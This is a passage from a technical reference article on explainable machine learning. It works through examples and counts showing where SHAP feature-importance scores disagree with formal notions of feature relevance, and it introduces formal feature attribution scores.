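| x₂ = 1 | Three 1s, two 0s and 7 | 5/3 |
| x₃ = 2 | Two 1s and two 0s | 1/2 |
| x₂ = 1 and x₃ = 2 | 1 and 0 | 1/2 |

The score of x₁ is the weighted sum of the changes that result from fixing it after each of these sets:

| Already fixed | Change from fixing x₁ | Weight | Contribution |
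|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 − 17/12 = −5/12 | 1/3 | −5/36 |
| x₂ | 1 − 5/3 = −2/3 | 1/6 | −4/36 |
| x₃ | 1 − 1/2 = 1/2 | 1/6 | 3/36 |
| x₂ and x₃ | 1 − 1/2 = 1/2 | 1/3 | 6/36 |

The contributions of x₁ add up to 0. Fixing x₂ changes the expected output only when nothing else is fixed. It raises the output from 17/12 to 5/3, or by 1/4, and with a weight of 1/3 this gives a score of 1/12. Fixing x₃ lowers the expected output by 11/12 when nothing else is fixed and by 7/6 when x₂ is fixed. With weights of 1/3 and 1/6, this gives a score of −11/36 − 7/36 = −1/2. The three scores add up to −5/12, which is this student's output minus the average.

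The relevant feature has a score of zero and both irrelevant features have nonzero scores, which is the exact reverse of what they should be. Someone who took the scores as measures of importance would conclude that the student's field of study mattered most and that her honours status did not matter at all.

A second tree in the article differs only in its predictions for arts students outside the honours programme, which are 2 and 3 instead of 4 and 7. The scores become 5/18, 1/36 and −2/9, so x₁ now ranks first. Both trees give the same predictions for honours students, and the student whose prediction is being explained does not study arts. Marques-Silva and Huang call the reason the ranking changes "inscrutable".

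The formula does show where the change comes from. If *s* is the output at (0, 0, 1) and *t* the output at (0, 1, 1), and everything else stays the same, the three scores are

$$\phi_1=\frac{18-(s+2t)}{36},\qquad \phi_2=\frac{t-s}{36},\qquad \phi_3=-\frac{s+2t}{36}$$

The first tree has *s* + 2*t* = 18, which makes the score of x₁ zero, and the second has *s* + 2*t* = 8. When *s* and *t* are not negative, x₁ has the largest absolute score only if *s* + 2*t* is below 9, and x₃ ranks above x₁ for every total above 9. The outputs must therefore be chosen carefully to produce an exact zero, but not to produce a wrong ranking.

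The researchers chose the outputs deliberately. *The Explanation Game* (2025), which uses later examples of the same type, states that the values at some of a tree's end points were chosen to force the scores of the influential features to zero. Examples like these prove that a conflict is possible, but finding out how often it happens requires a count. Marques-Silva and Huang say it would be fairly easy to create datasets from which standard tree-learning software would produce their two trees.

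### Class labels treated as numbers

Marques-Silva and Huang say the scores are misleading partly because the calculation uses the class values as numbers. We can instead replace the output with the prediction indicator, which is 1 where the model gives the same prediction as for the instance and 0 elsewhere. For both trees, the indicator is 1 when x₁ = 1 and 0 when x₁ = 0, so its expected value is 1 for every set that contains x₁ and 1/2 for every other set. The SHAP scores become 1/2, 0 and 0, which removes the disagreement.

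In the original tree, the instance's output of 1 is higher than one alternative, 0, and lower than the other two, 4 and 7. If we know nothing about a student, learning that she is an honours student lowers the expected number of activities, because it rules out the busy arts students. If we already know that she studies sciences, the same fact raises the expected number, because the alternative is no activities. These increases and decreases cancel exactly. The indicator has the same value for 0, 4 and 7, because they all differ from 1, so fixing x₁ can only raise its expected value.

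Whether averaging the outputs makes sense depends on what the numbers mean. An average of 17/12 activities is meaningful, but if the classes were code numbers for plant species, the average would mean nothing, and renumbering the species would change the SHAP scores without changing the classifier. Expected output therefore lacks strong value independence, a property that Létoffé and colleagues require of characteristic functions used for explanations. Under this property, the scores must stay the same after any relabelling that keeps the predicted class distinct from the others. Replacing the predicted class with 1 and all others with 0 is one such relabelling, so the property requires the tree and its prediction indicator to have the same scores.

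The same conflict can occur with only two binary features. Huang and Marques-Silva considered a model that outputs α whenever x₁ = 1, β at (0, 1) and γ at (0, 0). For the instance (1, 1), only x₁ is relevant as long as β and γ both differ from α. The scores are

$$\phi_1=\frac{\alpha}{2}-\frac{3\beta}{8}-\frac{\gamma}{8},\qquad \phi_2=\frac{\beta-\gamma}{8}$$

Setting α = (3β + γ)/4 makes the score of x₁ zero. For example, when the outputs are α = 3, β = 4 and γ = 0, x₁ scores 0 and x₂ scores 1/2. Infinitely many such models exist, because β and γ can be any two different numbers.

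The ranking can also be wrong when none of the Shapley values is zero. In the four-class model described earlier, which predicts class 1 whenever x₁ = 1, the Shapley values of x₁, x₂ and x₃ for the instance (1, 0, 0) are −1/24, −1/6 and −7/24. The only relevant feature, x₁, has the smallest absolute value.

### Models with numerical outputs

A defender of SHAP scores could object that these examples are artificial, because many models output a probability or another real number, not a class code. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024) address this objection in *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* by using regression models, which output real numbers.

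Their simplest example belongs to the family above. It outputs 1 when x₁ = 1, 3/2 at (0, 1) and −1/2 at (0, 0). For the instance (1, 1), the scores are 0 for x₁ and 1/4 for x₂. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) reports the same two scores for a regression model with two features.

Because that model has only three possible outputs, Létoffé and colleagues constructed another whose output can take any value in certain ranges. Its two features are independent and uniform between −1/2 and 3/2. The output is x₁ if x₁ is at least 1/2. If x₁ is less than 1/2, the output is x₂ + 1 when x₂ is at least 1/2 and x₂ − 2 when it is not. The instance is (1, 1), and its output is 1. The tolerance δ, within which an output counts as unchanged, must be less than 1/4 here.

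Only x₁ is relevant, because fixing x₁ = 1 determines the output whatever x₂ is, while fixing x₂ still lets the output change with x₁. The expected outputs are as follows.

| Features fixed | None | x₁ | x₂ | x₁ and x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected output | 1/2 | 1 | 3/2 | 1 |

Fixing x₁ first raises the expected output by 1/2, and fixing x₁ after x₂ lowers the expected output by 1/2, so the score of x₁ is 0. Fixing x₂ first raises the expected output by 1, and fixing x₂ after x₁ changes nothing, so the score of x₂ is 1/2.

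This function jumps at x₁ = 1/2, while many trained models are continuous. Létoffé and colleagues therefore gave a third example that is Lipschitz-continuous, which means that the change in output is never more than a fixed multiple of the change in input. Researchers use this property to make models robust, because it limits the effect of a small alteration. Both features are uniform between 0 and 2, and the instance is again (1, 1). The formula contains a free constant. If we set it to 1/2, the function simplifies to

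$$f(x_1,x_2)=1+(x_1-1)\,k$$

where *k* depends on the region:

| | x₂ ≤ 1 | x₂ ≥ 1 |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ ≤ 1 | 1 | 14x₂ − 13 |
| x₁ ≥ 1 | 3 | 5 − 2x₂ |

Since *k* is always positive, the output is 1 exactly when x₁ = 1. The formulas give the same value where the regions meet, so the output has no jumps. The outputs for two inputs never differ by more than about 21 times the distance between the inputs. The expected outputs are again 1/2, 1, 3/2 and 1, so x₁ scores 0 and x₂ scores 1/2.

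Lipschitz continuity doesn't prevent the conflict because it limits only how fast the output changes. SHAP scores average over the whole square, which is large enough for a continuous function to rise and fall by the amounts needed.

Létoffé and colleagues also claim that such examples exist among functions that can be differentiated any number of times. They only sketch the argument. In narrow strips around the lines where the formula changes, they replace the function with polynomials that match its values and derivatives at the edges and keep the same average. A simpler function, constructed for this reference, proves the claim directly. With both features again uniform between 0 and 2 and the instance at (1, 1), let

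$$f(x_1,x_2)=1+(x_1-1)^2\,\bigl[1-6(x_2-1)^2\bigr]$$

This function is a polynomial, so all its derivatives exist and it is Lipschitz-continuous on the square. If x₁ = 1, the output is 1 whatever x₂ is. If x₂ = 1, the output varies between 1 and 2 as x₁ changes, so with any tolerance below 1 only x₁ is relevant. The average of (x₁ − 1)² is 1/3, and the average of the square bracket is 1 − 6/3 = −1. The expected output is therefore 2/3 with nothing fixed, 4/3 with only x₂ fixed at 1, and 1 whenever x₁ is fixed at 1. Fixing x₁ first adds 1/3 to the expected output, and fixing it second subtracts 1/3, so the Shapley value of x₁ is 0. The Shapley value of x₂ is 1/3.

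The objection about class labels does not apply to the regression models, but the source of the conflict is similar. SHAP scores divide up the size of the output, whereas formal explanations depend only on whether the output stays the same. In the regression model with the jump, for instance, the prediction indicator is 1 when x₁ is within δ of 1, and 0 otherwise. Its SHAP scores are 1 − δ for x₁ and 0 for x₂, which agree with the formal explanations.

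### Features that oppose the prediction

Using the prediction indicator does not remove every disagreement. For the approved applicant in the lending example, the rule's output is already the prediction indicator, yet the applicant's debts (x₂) have a score of −1/8 because they count against approval. Removing them does not help an attacker who wants the rule to refuse the applicant, so no minimal adversarial example changes x₂.

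The same holds for any feature whose value in the instance only ever works against the prediction. Suppose that setting feature *i* to the instance's value never turns a changed prediction back into the original one, whatever the other features are. If an adversarial example changes feature *i*, restoring that feature gives another adversarial example with one change fewer. No minimal adversarial example therefore changes feature *i*, so the feature is irrelevant. But its SHAP score for the prediction indicator is negative if the features are independent, all their values are possible and the feature ever makes a difference, because fixing it at the instance's value can only make the original prediction less likely on average.

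An opposing feature can even have the largest score. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) gives an example with four binary features. The model outputs 1 if x₄ = 1 and exactly two of x₁, x₂ and x₃ are 1, and otherwise outputs 0. For the instance (1, 1, 1, 1), the output is 0 because x₁, x₂ and x₃ are all 1. Changing any one of these three changes the output to 1. The only abductive explanation is {x₁, x₂, x₃}, so x₄ is irrelevant. Yet x₄ has a SHAP score of 0.17, while the other three have about −0.12 each.

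Because the prediction here is 0, the positive score for x₄ means that x₄ = 1 pushes the output up, away from the prediction. For the prediction indicator, all the signs reverse, giving −0.17 for x₄ and 0.12 for the others. Ranking by these signed scores correctly puts x₄ last, but ranking by absolute value puts it first.

Huang and Marques-Silva warn against concluding from the score that changing x₄ helps to change the prediction, since no minimal change involves it. The value of x₄ does affect how secure the prediction is. Because x₄ is 1, an attacker can alter the output by changing just one other feature. The attacker would leave x₄ unchanged, since if it were 0, no change to the other three features could alter the output.

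The construction works with four or more features. The model outputs 1 if the last feature is 1 and exactly one of the others is 0, and every feature of the instance is 1. The gap widens as features are added. With ten features, the last feature, which is irrelevant, scores about 0.099. That is about eight times as large in absolute value as the score of each of the other nine, about −0.012, although changing any one of those nine alone changes the prediction.

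An opposing feature can also make a supporting feature irrelevant. Another model from Huang and Marques-Silva has three binary features and outputs 1 if x₁ = 1 and at least one of x₂ and x₃ is 1. For the instance (0, 0, 1), the output is 0. The value x₂ = 0 supports this prediction because it makes an output of 1 less likely. But x₃ is already 1, so x₂ matters only if x₃ changes to 0, and that change would also favour the original prediction. A minimal adversarial example changes only x₁. For the prediction indicator, the SHAP scores are 5/12 for x₁, 1/24 for x₂ and −1/12 for x₃. The irrelevant feature x₂ has a positive score, so ignoring features with negative scores does not always leave only relevant ones.

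Huang and Marques-Silva show how to build a model with any number of features, from three upwards, in which an irrelevant feature has a non-zero score. They start with two rules on the same features, where the second outputs 1 wherever the first does and also for some other inputs. A new feature selects the first rule when it is 0 and the second when it is 1. The instance is an input for which both rules output 0, with the new feature set to 1. Changing the new feature from 0 to 1 can change the model's output from 0 to 1 but never from 1 to 0, so the feature counts against the prediction of 0.

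### Contributions that cancel

So far, relevant features have scored zero because the model had outputs both above and below the instance's output. A relevant feature can also score zero when the output is the prediction indicator. In an example from Huang and Marques-Silva, which appeared earlier with different numbering, the model outputs x₁ when x₃ = 0 and x₂ when x₃ = 1. For the instance (1, 1, 1), the output is 1 and all three features are relevant, as before, but the SHAP scores are 1/8 for x₁, 3/8 for x₂ and 0 for x₃.

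Fixing x₃ = 1 has these effects:

| Already fixed | Expected output before | Expected output after | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 0 |
| x₁ | 3/4 | 1/2 | 1/6 | −1/24 |
| x₂ | 3/4 | 1 | 1/6 | 1/24 |
| x₁ and x₂ | 1 | 1 | 1/3 | 0 |

If we know only that x₁ = 1, fixing x₃ = 1 makes the model use x₂, which could be 0, so the prediction becomes less certain. If we know only that x₂ = 1, fixing x₃ = 1 makes the model use x₂, so the prediction becomes certain. These effects are equal and opposite, so they cancel and x₃ scores 0 even though it can affect the output. The dummy axiom allows this, because it requires only that a feature with no effect gets 0.

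Huang and Marques-Silva show that the same cancellation can occur in models with any odd number of features from three upwards. They take any rule that is not constant, make a copy of it that uses new features, and add one more feature that selects which of the two rules the model uses. In the instance being explained, the copied features have the same values as the originals, and both rules output 1. For any set of fixed features, swapping each original with its copy gives another set of the same size. Fixing the selector as well raises the expected output for one set by as much as it lowers it for the other. The two sets have equal weights, so the selector's score is zero. The selector is still relevant, because adding it to any abductive explanation of the selected rule gives an abductive explanation of the whole model.

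They also combine this idea with an opposing feature. One resulting model has four features. For the instance (0, 0, 1, 1), the relevant feature x₄ gets a score of 0 and the irrelevant feature x₃ gets 1/12.

With the prediction indicator, an irrelevant feature can get a non-zero Shapley value only through sets that are insufficient both with and without it. Adding a feature to a sufficient set contributes nothing, because the prediction is already certain. Adding an irrelevant feature to an insufficient set never makes the set sufficient. If it did, the enlarged set would contain an abductive explanation without that feature, so the original set would already have been sufficient.

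The score of an irrelevant feature thus comes entirely from changes in how likely the prediction is, none of which make it certain. A relevant feature makes at least one insufficient set sufficient, which adds to its score, but negative contributions from other sets can cancel this out. In the table above, adding x₃ to {x₂} makes the set sufficient, whereas adding it to {x₁} makes the prediction less likely without affecting sufficiency. The calculation counts contributions from all possible sets of fixed features, which is the other reason Marques-Silva and Huang give for misleading scores.

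### A condition under which the zeros agree

In 2023, Huang and Marques-Silva described it as an open question which families of classifiers are guaranteed not to have misleading SHAP scores. The causes above suggest a partial answer, which is worked out here for this reference. It has four assumptions:

- Each feature has two possible values, and both have a positive probability.
- The features are independent.
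- The output is the prediction indicator.
- Moving a feature to the instance's value never turns a kept prediction into a changed one, whatever values the other features have.

Under these assumptions, a feature's SHAP score is zero exactly when the feature is irrelevant.

To prove this, let *g* be the prediction indicator. For a feature *i*, let *āᵢ* be the value that differs from the instance's value *aᵢ*, and let *p* be the probability of *āᵢ*. If *S* is a set of features without *i*, independence gives

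$$v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)=p\;\mathbf{E}\bigl[\,g(x\text{ with }x_i=a_i)-g(x\text{ with }x_i=\bar a_i)\;\big|\;x_j=a_j\text{ for all }j\in S\,\bigr]$$

By the last assumption, the difference inside the expectation is never negative, so no contribution is negative and the score is zero only if every contribution is zero. The sets *S* include the empty set, and when *S* is empty, no features are fixed and every input has a positive probability. The score is therefore zero exactly when feature *i* never affects whether the model keeps its prediction.

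It remains to show that a feature is irrelevant exactly when it never affects whether the prediction changes. If feature *i* has no effect, restoring its original value in an adversarial example leaves the prediction changed, so no minimal adversarial example changes feature *i*, which makes it irrelevant.

Now suppose feature *i* has an effect. Then there is an adversarial example *x* with *xᵢ* = *āᵢ* that stops being adversarial when we restore feature *i*. The features that *x* changes include a contrastive explanation *Y*. If *Y* did not contain *i*, we could restore feature *i* in *x* and then restore every other changed feature outside *Y*. The first step returns the model to its original prediction, and by the last assumption, the later restorations would not change it. But the features are binary, so the resulting input is the only one that changes exactly the features in *Y*, and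 it must be adversarial because *Y* is a contrastive explanation. This is a contradiction, so *Y* contains *i*, and feature *i* is relevant.

The lending rule meets the condition for some applicants but not others. For an applicant with a steady income and no debts, both values favour approval. Either value alone guarantees approval, so both features are relevant, and each has a SHAP score of 1/8. For the applicant with a steady income and debts, the last assumption fails because moving x₂ to 1 can turn an approval into a refusal. More generally, if a rule responds to each feature in only one direction, the last assumption holds for an instance whose values all favour the prediction. Many real instances will have some values that favour the prediction and others that oppose it.

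The restriction to binary features is also necessary. In a simplified version of the earlier example with two real-valued features, suppose that x₁ can be 0, 1 or 2 and x₂ can be 0 or 1, all with equal probability. The instance is (0, 0), and the prediction changes if x₁ = 2 or if both features are 1. If the prediction has not changed, returning a feature to 0 never changes it, so the last assumption holds. Changing x₁ to 2 alone changes the prediction, so x₂ is irrelevant, but its SHAP score is 1/12, compared with 5/12 for x₁. x₂ affects the prediction only when x₁ = 1, and an attacker who can change x₁ can set it to 2 instead. With more than two values per feature, the other assumptions still guarantee a positive score for every relevant feature, but irrelevant features can have positive scores too.

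If the features are not independent, a feature that the model ignores can have a non-zero Shapley value. Suppose a model outputs x₁ and never uses x₂. Each feature is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the two have the same value 90% of the time. For the instance (1, 1), fixing x₂ = 1 raises the expected output from 0.5 to 0.9, because it makes x₁ = 1 more likely. The Shapley values are 0.3 for x₁ and 0.2 for x₂. Under Lundberg and Lee's approximation, which treats the features as independent, the value for x₂ is 0.

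When all four assumptions hold, every relevant feature ranks above every irrelevant one, whether we order by signed or absolute score, because no score is negative. The assumptions don't determine the order among the relevant features. Suppose a model outputs 1 only if x₁ and x₂ are both 1, and the instance is (1, 1). The two features are independent, but x₁ is 1 with probability 0.9 and x₂ with probability 0.5. The only abductive explanation is {x₁, x₂}, and changing either feature alone changes the prediction, so the two features have the same role in the formal explanations. The SHAP scores are 0.075 for x₁ and 0.475 for x₂. Since x₁ is usually 1, fixing it at 1 raises the expected output only a little.

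## How often they disagree when both are computed exactly

To count how often SHAP scores conflict with relevance, we must compute the scores exactly and determine with certainty which features are relevant. We can do both for only a few kinds of model.

### Which models allow an exact comparison

Exact SHAP scores are hard to compute because they contain the answer to a counting problem. Suppose a model has *n* binary features, equally likely inputs and an output of 0 or 1. By efficiency, the scores for an instance *a* add up to *f*(*a*) minus the average output, and the average output is the share of inputs that give 1. Anyone who has the scores can therefore count those inputs:

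$$\bigl|\{x : f(x)=1\}\bigr| = 2^n\Bigl(f(a)-\sum_{i}\phi_i\Bigr)$$

In the lending example, the scores add up to 1/4 and *f*(*a*) is 1, so the formula gives 4 × 3/4 = 3 approved inputs, which is correct.

Arenas, Barceló and colleagues prove in *The Tractability of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations over Deterministic and Decomposable Boolean Circuits* (2020) that computing exact scores is #P-hard for some logical formulas, using a reduction from counting. #P is the class of problems that ask how many solutions exist, where each solution is easy to check. Under widely held assumptions, no algorithm solves the hardest of these problems in polynomial time. Formulas like "(x₁ and x₂) or (x₃ and x₄)" are hard when they have many overlapping groups. Rules that compare a weighted sum of the features with a threshold are also hard, because counting the inputs that pass is a version of the knapsack problem.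 A neural network can contain such a rule, so computing exact scores is hard for neural networks in general too.

Decision trees are easier because each input reaches exactly one end point. The expected output is a sum over the end points, so by additivity one can calculate the scores for each end point separately and add them. As a tree, the lending rule tests x₁ and approves if it is 1. Otherwise it tests x₂ and approves if that is 0. For the applicant at (1, 1), fixing x₁ raises the chance of reaching the approval at x₁ = 1 from 1/2 to 1, which gives x₁ a score of 1/2. The chance of reaching the approval at (0, 0) is 1/4 with nothing fixed and 0 once either feature is fixed at 1, which gives each feature −1/8. The totals are 3/8 for x₁ and −1/8 for x₂, as before.

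*On the Complexity of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations* (2021), by the same researchers, gives a polynomial-time method for a wider class of models, deterministic and decomposable circuits. These are networks of AND, OR and NOT gates with two restrictions. The inputs to an AND gate never share a feature, so their probabilities multiply if the features are independent. The inputs to an OR gate are never true together, so their probabilities add. Binary decision trees are a special case of these circuits. Lundberg and colleagues had published a fast algorithm for decision trees in 2020, but Van den Broeck and colleagues pointed out that it was incorrect.

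Additivity also applies to a model whose output is the sum of many trees, but not to a class determined by a vote or a threshold, because the class is not a sum of the trees' outputs.

According to Huang and Marques-Silva, deciding whether a feature is relevant is believed to be harder in general than any problem in NP, but it takes polynomial time for decision trees. For deterministic and decomposable circuits, it is NP-complete, although SHAP scores can be computed in polynomial time. A repaired score that is zero exactly for the irrelevant features therefore can't be computed in polynomial time on these circuits unless P = NP.

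### All functions of four binary features

With only two binary features, we can check every possible function. Fourteen of them are not constant. Four of these depend on a single feature, and two depend only on whether the features are equal. In these six, a feature's Shapley value is zero exactly when the feature is irrelevant, for every instance. The other eight are versions of the lending rule, in which one of the four inputs has a different output from the rest. Each has two instances with an irrelevant feature, whose Shapley value is 1/8 in absolute value, compared with 3/8 for the relevant one. An irrelevant feature has a non-zero value for at least one instance in 8 of the 14 functions (57%), but in only 16 of the 56 instances (29%). It never ranks above a relevant feature in absolute value.

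Huang and Marques-Silva automated this check for the 65,534 non-constant functions of four features. Each function has 16 instances, for a total of 1,048,544. For each set of fixed features, a function's truth table gives the average output and shows whether the output is constant. The averages determine the SHAP scores. The sets that make the output constant are the sufficient sets, which determine the relevant features. The table combines the definitions and counts from the two versions of *Explainability is Not a Game* and adds percentages of instances calculated for this reference.

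| Issue | Condition for one instance | Functions with at least one case | Cases as % of instances |
|---|---|---|---|
| I1 | An irrelevant feature has a non-zero score | 65,320 (99.67%) | 74.6 |
| I2 | An irrelevant feature has a larger absolute score than a relevant one | 40,448 (61.72%) | 10.0 |
| I3 | A relevant feature scores 0 | 7,800 (11.90%) | 4.1 |
| I4 | I1 and I3 both occur | 2,592 (3.96%) | 0.5 |
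| I5 | An irrelevant feature has the largest absolute score of all | 1,248 (1.90%) | 0.2 |
| I6 | An irrelevant and a relevant feature have scores with the same sign | 36,064 (55.03%) | 10.5 |
| I7 | I2 and I6 occur for the same pair of features | 7,632 (11.65%) | 1.1 |
| I8 | Every relevant feature scores 0 and every irrelevant one does not | 0 | 0 |

The percentages of functions are much higher than the percentages of instances, because a function counts if the issue occurs in any one of its 16 instances. The last column is an upper limit on the share of instances affected, since one instance can contain several cases. I2, the reversal of a relevant and an irrelevant feature, occurs in 62% of functions but in at most 10% of instances. On average, a function with reversals has them in at most 2.6 of its 16 instances.

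I1 occurs in almost all functions because even a rule as simple as "x₁ and x₂" produces it. At (1, 0), the value x₂ = 0 guarantees the output, so x₁ is irrelevant, yet its score is 1/8. Only 214 functions avoid I1. Thirty of them depend only on whether the number of 1s among certain features is odd or even, so each of those features is relevant to every prediction.

An irrelevant feature with a large score may simply oppose the prediction, and I6 and I7 bear on this objection. Marques-Silva and Huang reject sign as an explanation for the conflict, and I7 shows that reversals can occur between two features with the same sign. But there are only 11 cases of I7 for every 100 of I2. In the other I2 cases, the two features have opposite signs or the relevant one scores 0. The published counts do not show how many reversals would remain if the features were ranked by signed score.

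The most serious failures are rare. An irrelevant feature has the largest score in 1,664 instances, or about one in 630. Huang and Marques-Silva also found more than 1,500 instances in which every irrelevant feature has a larger absolute score than every relevant one. I8 never occurs here, but it does occur in the college tree, which has a three-valued feature and numerical outputs. *Explainability is Not a Game* suggests that such cases should be more common when features and outputs take more values.

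### Why the percentages do not carry over to larger functions

Five binary features already allow 4.3 billion functions, so an exhaustive count soon becomes impractical. Huang and Marques-Silva instead proved lower limits on the number of functions that show some of the issues. For I1, at least

$$2^{2^{n-1}}-n-3$$

functions of *n* features show the issue. With four features, this guarantees 249 functions, whereas the true number is 65,320. With five, it guarantees 65,528, or about 0.0015% of the total. The limits prove that the number of such functions grows without bound, but the guaranteed share shrinks towards zero, so they cannot settle how common the issues are. Huang and Marques-Silva call the limits "fairly loose" and leave the distribution of such functions to later research.

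A calculation made for this reference suggests that the rates per instance fall for arbitrary functions with many features. Suppose a coin toss decides each output. A feature can be irrelevant only if changing it alone keeps the prediction, which has probability 1/2. It must also not form a contrastive explanation with any other feature. For each other feature, the two form one with probability 1/4, because changing the other feature alone must keep the prediction and changing both must alter it. The average number of irrelevant features per instance is therefore at most

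$$\frac{n}{2}\left(\frac34\right)^{n-1}$$

This is 0.84 for four features but less than 0.004 for 30. So almost no instance of a random function with 30 features has an irrelevant feature, which a reversal requires.

Trained models differ from random functions, however. A decision tree may test only three or four features to make a prediction, which leaves many others irrelevant. The frequency of reversals in trained models therefore has to be counted directly in those models.

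### Published trees and models built from datasets

Huang and Marques-Silva made these counts for 13 models in two papers. The table gives the number of instances with a reversal, meaning that some irrelevant feature has a larger absolute score than some relevant one.

| Models | Features | Instances examined | With a reversal | Without a reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meningitis tree | 9 | 768 | 151 (19.7%) | 80.3% |
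| Textbook tree | 6 | 486 | 82 (16.9%) | 83.1% |
| Five decision diagrams | 6 or 8 | 866 | 222 (11.5% to 33.3% per diagram) | 66.7% to 88.5% |
| Six circuits | 6 to 10 | 3,200 | 995 (3.1% to 59.4% per circuit) | 40.6% to 96.9% |

The meningitis tree comes from a 2020 article by Lelis, Guzmán and Belmonte. The textbook tree, from Zhou's *Machine Learning* (2021), classifies fruit as ripe or unripe. Huang and Marques-Silva examined every possible input for both trees. They built the decision diagrams from public datasets. These diagrams are graphs that test the features in a fixed order, and their branches can rejoin. They tested 200 random instances from each dataset, except for a small one about patients recovering from surgery, where they tested all 66.

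The circuits come from an earlier paper by Huang and Marques-Silva, who trained decision trees on six datasets with binary features and converted them into circuits. Across all 13 models, 3,870 of the 5,320 instances (73%) have no reversal. But in three of the circuits, more than half of the instances have a reversal.

Two predictions of the meningitis tree show how different the reversals can be. One is for a patient over five years old from a rural area who has a headache and is in a coma, but has no petechiae (small spots of bleeding under the skin), stiff neck, vomiting or seizures. The abductive explanations are {1, 4} and {1, 5}, where feature 1 is age, 4 is vomiting and 5 is the type of area. The largest scores are:

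| Feature | SHAP score | Relevant? |
|---|---|---|
| 1: age | 0.3572 | Yes |
| 2: petechiae | −0.1428 | No |
| 4: vomiting | 0.0449 | Yes |
| 5: type of area | 0.0449 | Yes |
| 3: neck stiffness | −0.0178 | No |

Petechiae rank second by absolute score, above two relevant features. When petechiae are present, this tree predicts the same class whatever the other features are, so their absence counts against the prediction. Ranking by signed score puts the three relevant features first and petechiae last, so the reversal here comes entirely from ignoring the sign.

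The other patient is also over five, lives in a city, and has petechiae, a stiff neck, seizures and a headache, but no vomiting or coma. The abductive explanations are {2}, {1, 3}, {1, 4} and {1, 5, 6, 7}, where feature 6 is seizures and feature 7 is headache. The type of area is relevant but scores 0, while the irrelevant features coma and gender score −0.0003 and 0.0004. Gender therefore ranks above the type of area in either order, which is a reversal.

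But these differences are tiny compared with the scores for petechiae (0.1373) and age (0.1172), which rank first and second. By hitting-set duality, those two features are also the smallest set whose change can alter the prediction, so a reader who looked at the top two scores would not be misled about how to change it. The type of area occurs in only one contrastive explanation, {2, 3, 4, 5}, so it matters only to an attacker who changes four features.

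### Reversals among the top features

Huang and Marques-Silva also checked the top of the ranking for the six circuits, meaning the top two places for models with six features and the top three for the others. In three circuits, no irrelevant feature took a top place ahead of a relevant one, although one of these circuits had the highest rate of reversals in the full ranking, 59.4%. In the other three, an irrelevant feature did so in 25.0%, 30.9% and 45.7% of instances. Over all 3,200 instances, the rate is about 13%, compared with 31% for reversals anywhere in the ranking.

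The 45.7% figure is for xd6, a dataset with nine features. Huang and Marques-Silva highlight the instance (0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0), for which the circuit predicts 0. Feature 5 ranks first, but the irrelevant features 4 and 6 come next, above six relevant features. They write that this ranking would lead a person to look at irrelevant features and possibly overlook relevant ones.

A simple rule reproduces this ranking. The output is 1 if all the features in at least one of three groups (1 to 3, 4 to 6 or 7 to 9) are 1. In this instance, x₅ is the only 0 in the middle group, so it is in every abductive explanation. The other groups each contain three 0s, and any one of them is enough to keep its group from being all 1s. For the prediction indicator, the SHAP scores under this rule, calculated for this report, are 0.281 for x₅, −0.076 for x₄ and x₆, and 0.034 for each of the six remaining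 features. Features 4 and 6 have larger absolute scores than those six because the middle group needs only one change to become all 1s, while the other groups need three. Ranked by signed score, features 4 and 6 would come last.

### Inputs, model size and the choice of criterion

All these counts assume that every input is equally likely. This assumption affects only the SHAP scores, because relevance depends on which inputs are possible, not how probable they are. It matters most where data are scarce. Huang and Marques-Silva built the diagram for patients recovering from surgery from 66 rows of data, but it has 4,860 possible inputs, so the scores depend almost entirely on outputs for combinations of values that are not in the data.

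The models are also small, with at most ten features, and the criterion becomes stricter as features are added. An instance counts as a reversal if even one pair of a relevant and an irrelevant feature is in the wrong order, however small the difference. With three relevant and six irrelevant features, there are 18 such pairs. The rates therefore measure how often the ranking contains any error, and give little indication of how wrong it is.

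Huang and Marques-Silva answer the objection about small models by noting that exact scores are infeasible to compute for complex ones, and that "no sound theory can withstand a single counterexample". This is a good reply to anyone who claims that SHAP scores always respect relevance, but it doesn't show how often a ranking will mislead, which depends on the models and inputs people actually use. They also report, without figures, that Boolean classifiers showed far more issues in initial experiments with baselines, where features outside the set take the values of a reference input instead of varying.

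More realistic probabilities could change the rates considerably, and the method of Arenas and colleagues works with them if the features are independent. In the meningitis tree, uniform inputs mean that half of all patients have petechiae. With independent features, the score for not having petechiae is proportional to the probability of having them. If only 5% of patients had them, the first patient's score for this feature would shrink from −0.143 to −0.014. That is smaller in absolute value than the current scores of the two relevant features it outranks, though those scores would also change.

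## Importance scores built from formal explanations and adversarial examples

Relevance only divides features into two groups, so comparing whole rankings requires formal explanations to give each feature a score too. Researchers have proposed several such scores since 2023. All of them assign zero to the irrelevant features and only to those, but they weight the relevant features differently.

### Counting abductive explanations

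Yu, Ignatiev and Stuckey (2023), in *On Formal Feature Attribution and Its Approximation*, proposed the simplest score. Formal feature attribution, or FFA, is the share of an instance's abductive explanations that contain a given feature. If 𝒜 is the set of those explanations, then

$$\text{FFA}_i=\frac{|\{X\in\mathcal A : i\in X\}|}{|\mathcal A|}$$

Their example is a small model of three decision trees that predicts whether a person's income is below $50,000. Each tree contributes a number, and the model predicts a low income if the sum is negative. For a separated man with a bachelor's degree who works at most 40 hours a week, the sum is −0.4073. His education and working hours together barely guarantee the prediction, since changing the other features could raise the sum to −0.0010. His education and marital status also guarantee it. These two pairs are the only abductive explanations.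 Education is in both, so its FFA is 1, while working hours and marital status are each in one and have an FFA of 1/2.

FFA ignores the size of an explanation. Yu and colleagues concede that a feature found in many explanations of size 2 is arguably more important than one found in equally many of size 10. Their weighted version therefore divides each explanation's single vote equally among its features:

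$$\text{WFFA}_i=\frac{1}{|\mathcal A|}\sum_{X\in\mathcal A,\; i\in X}\frac{1}{|X|}$$

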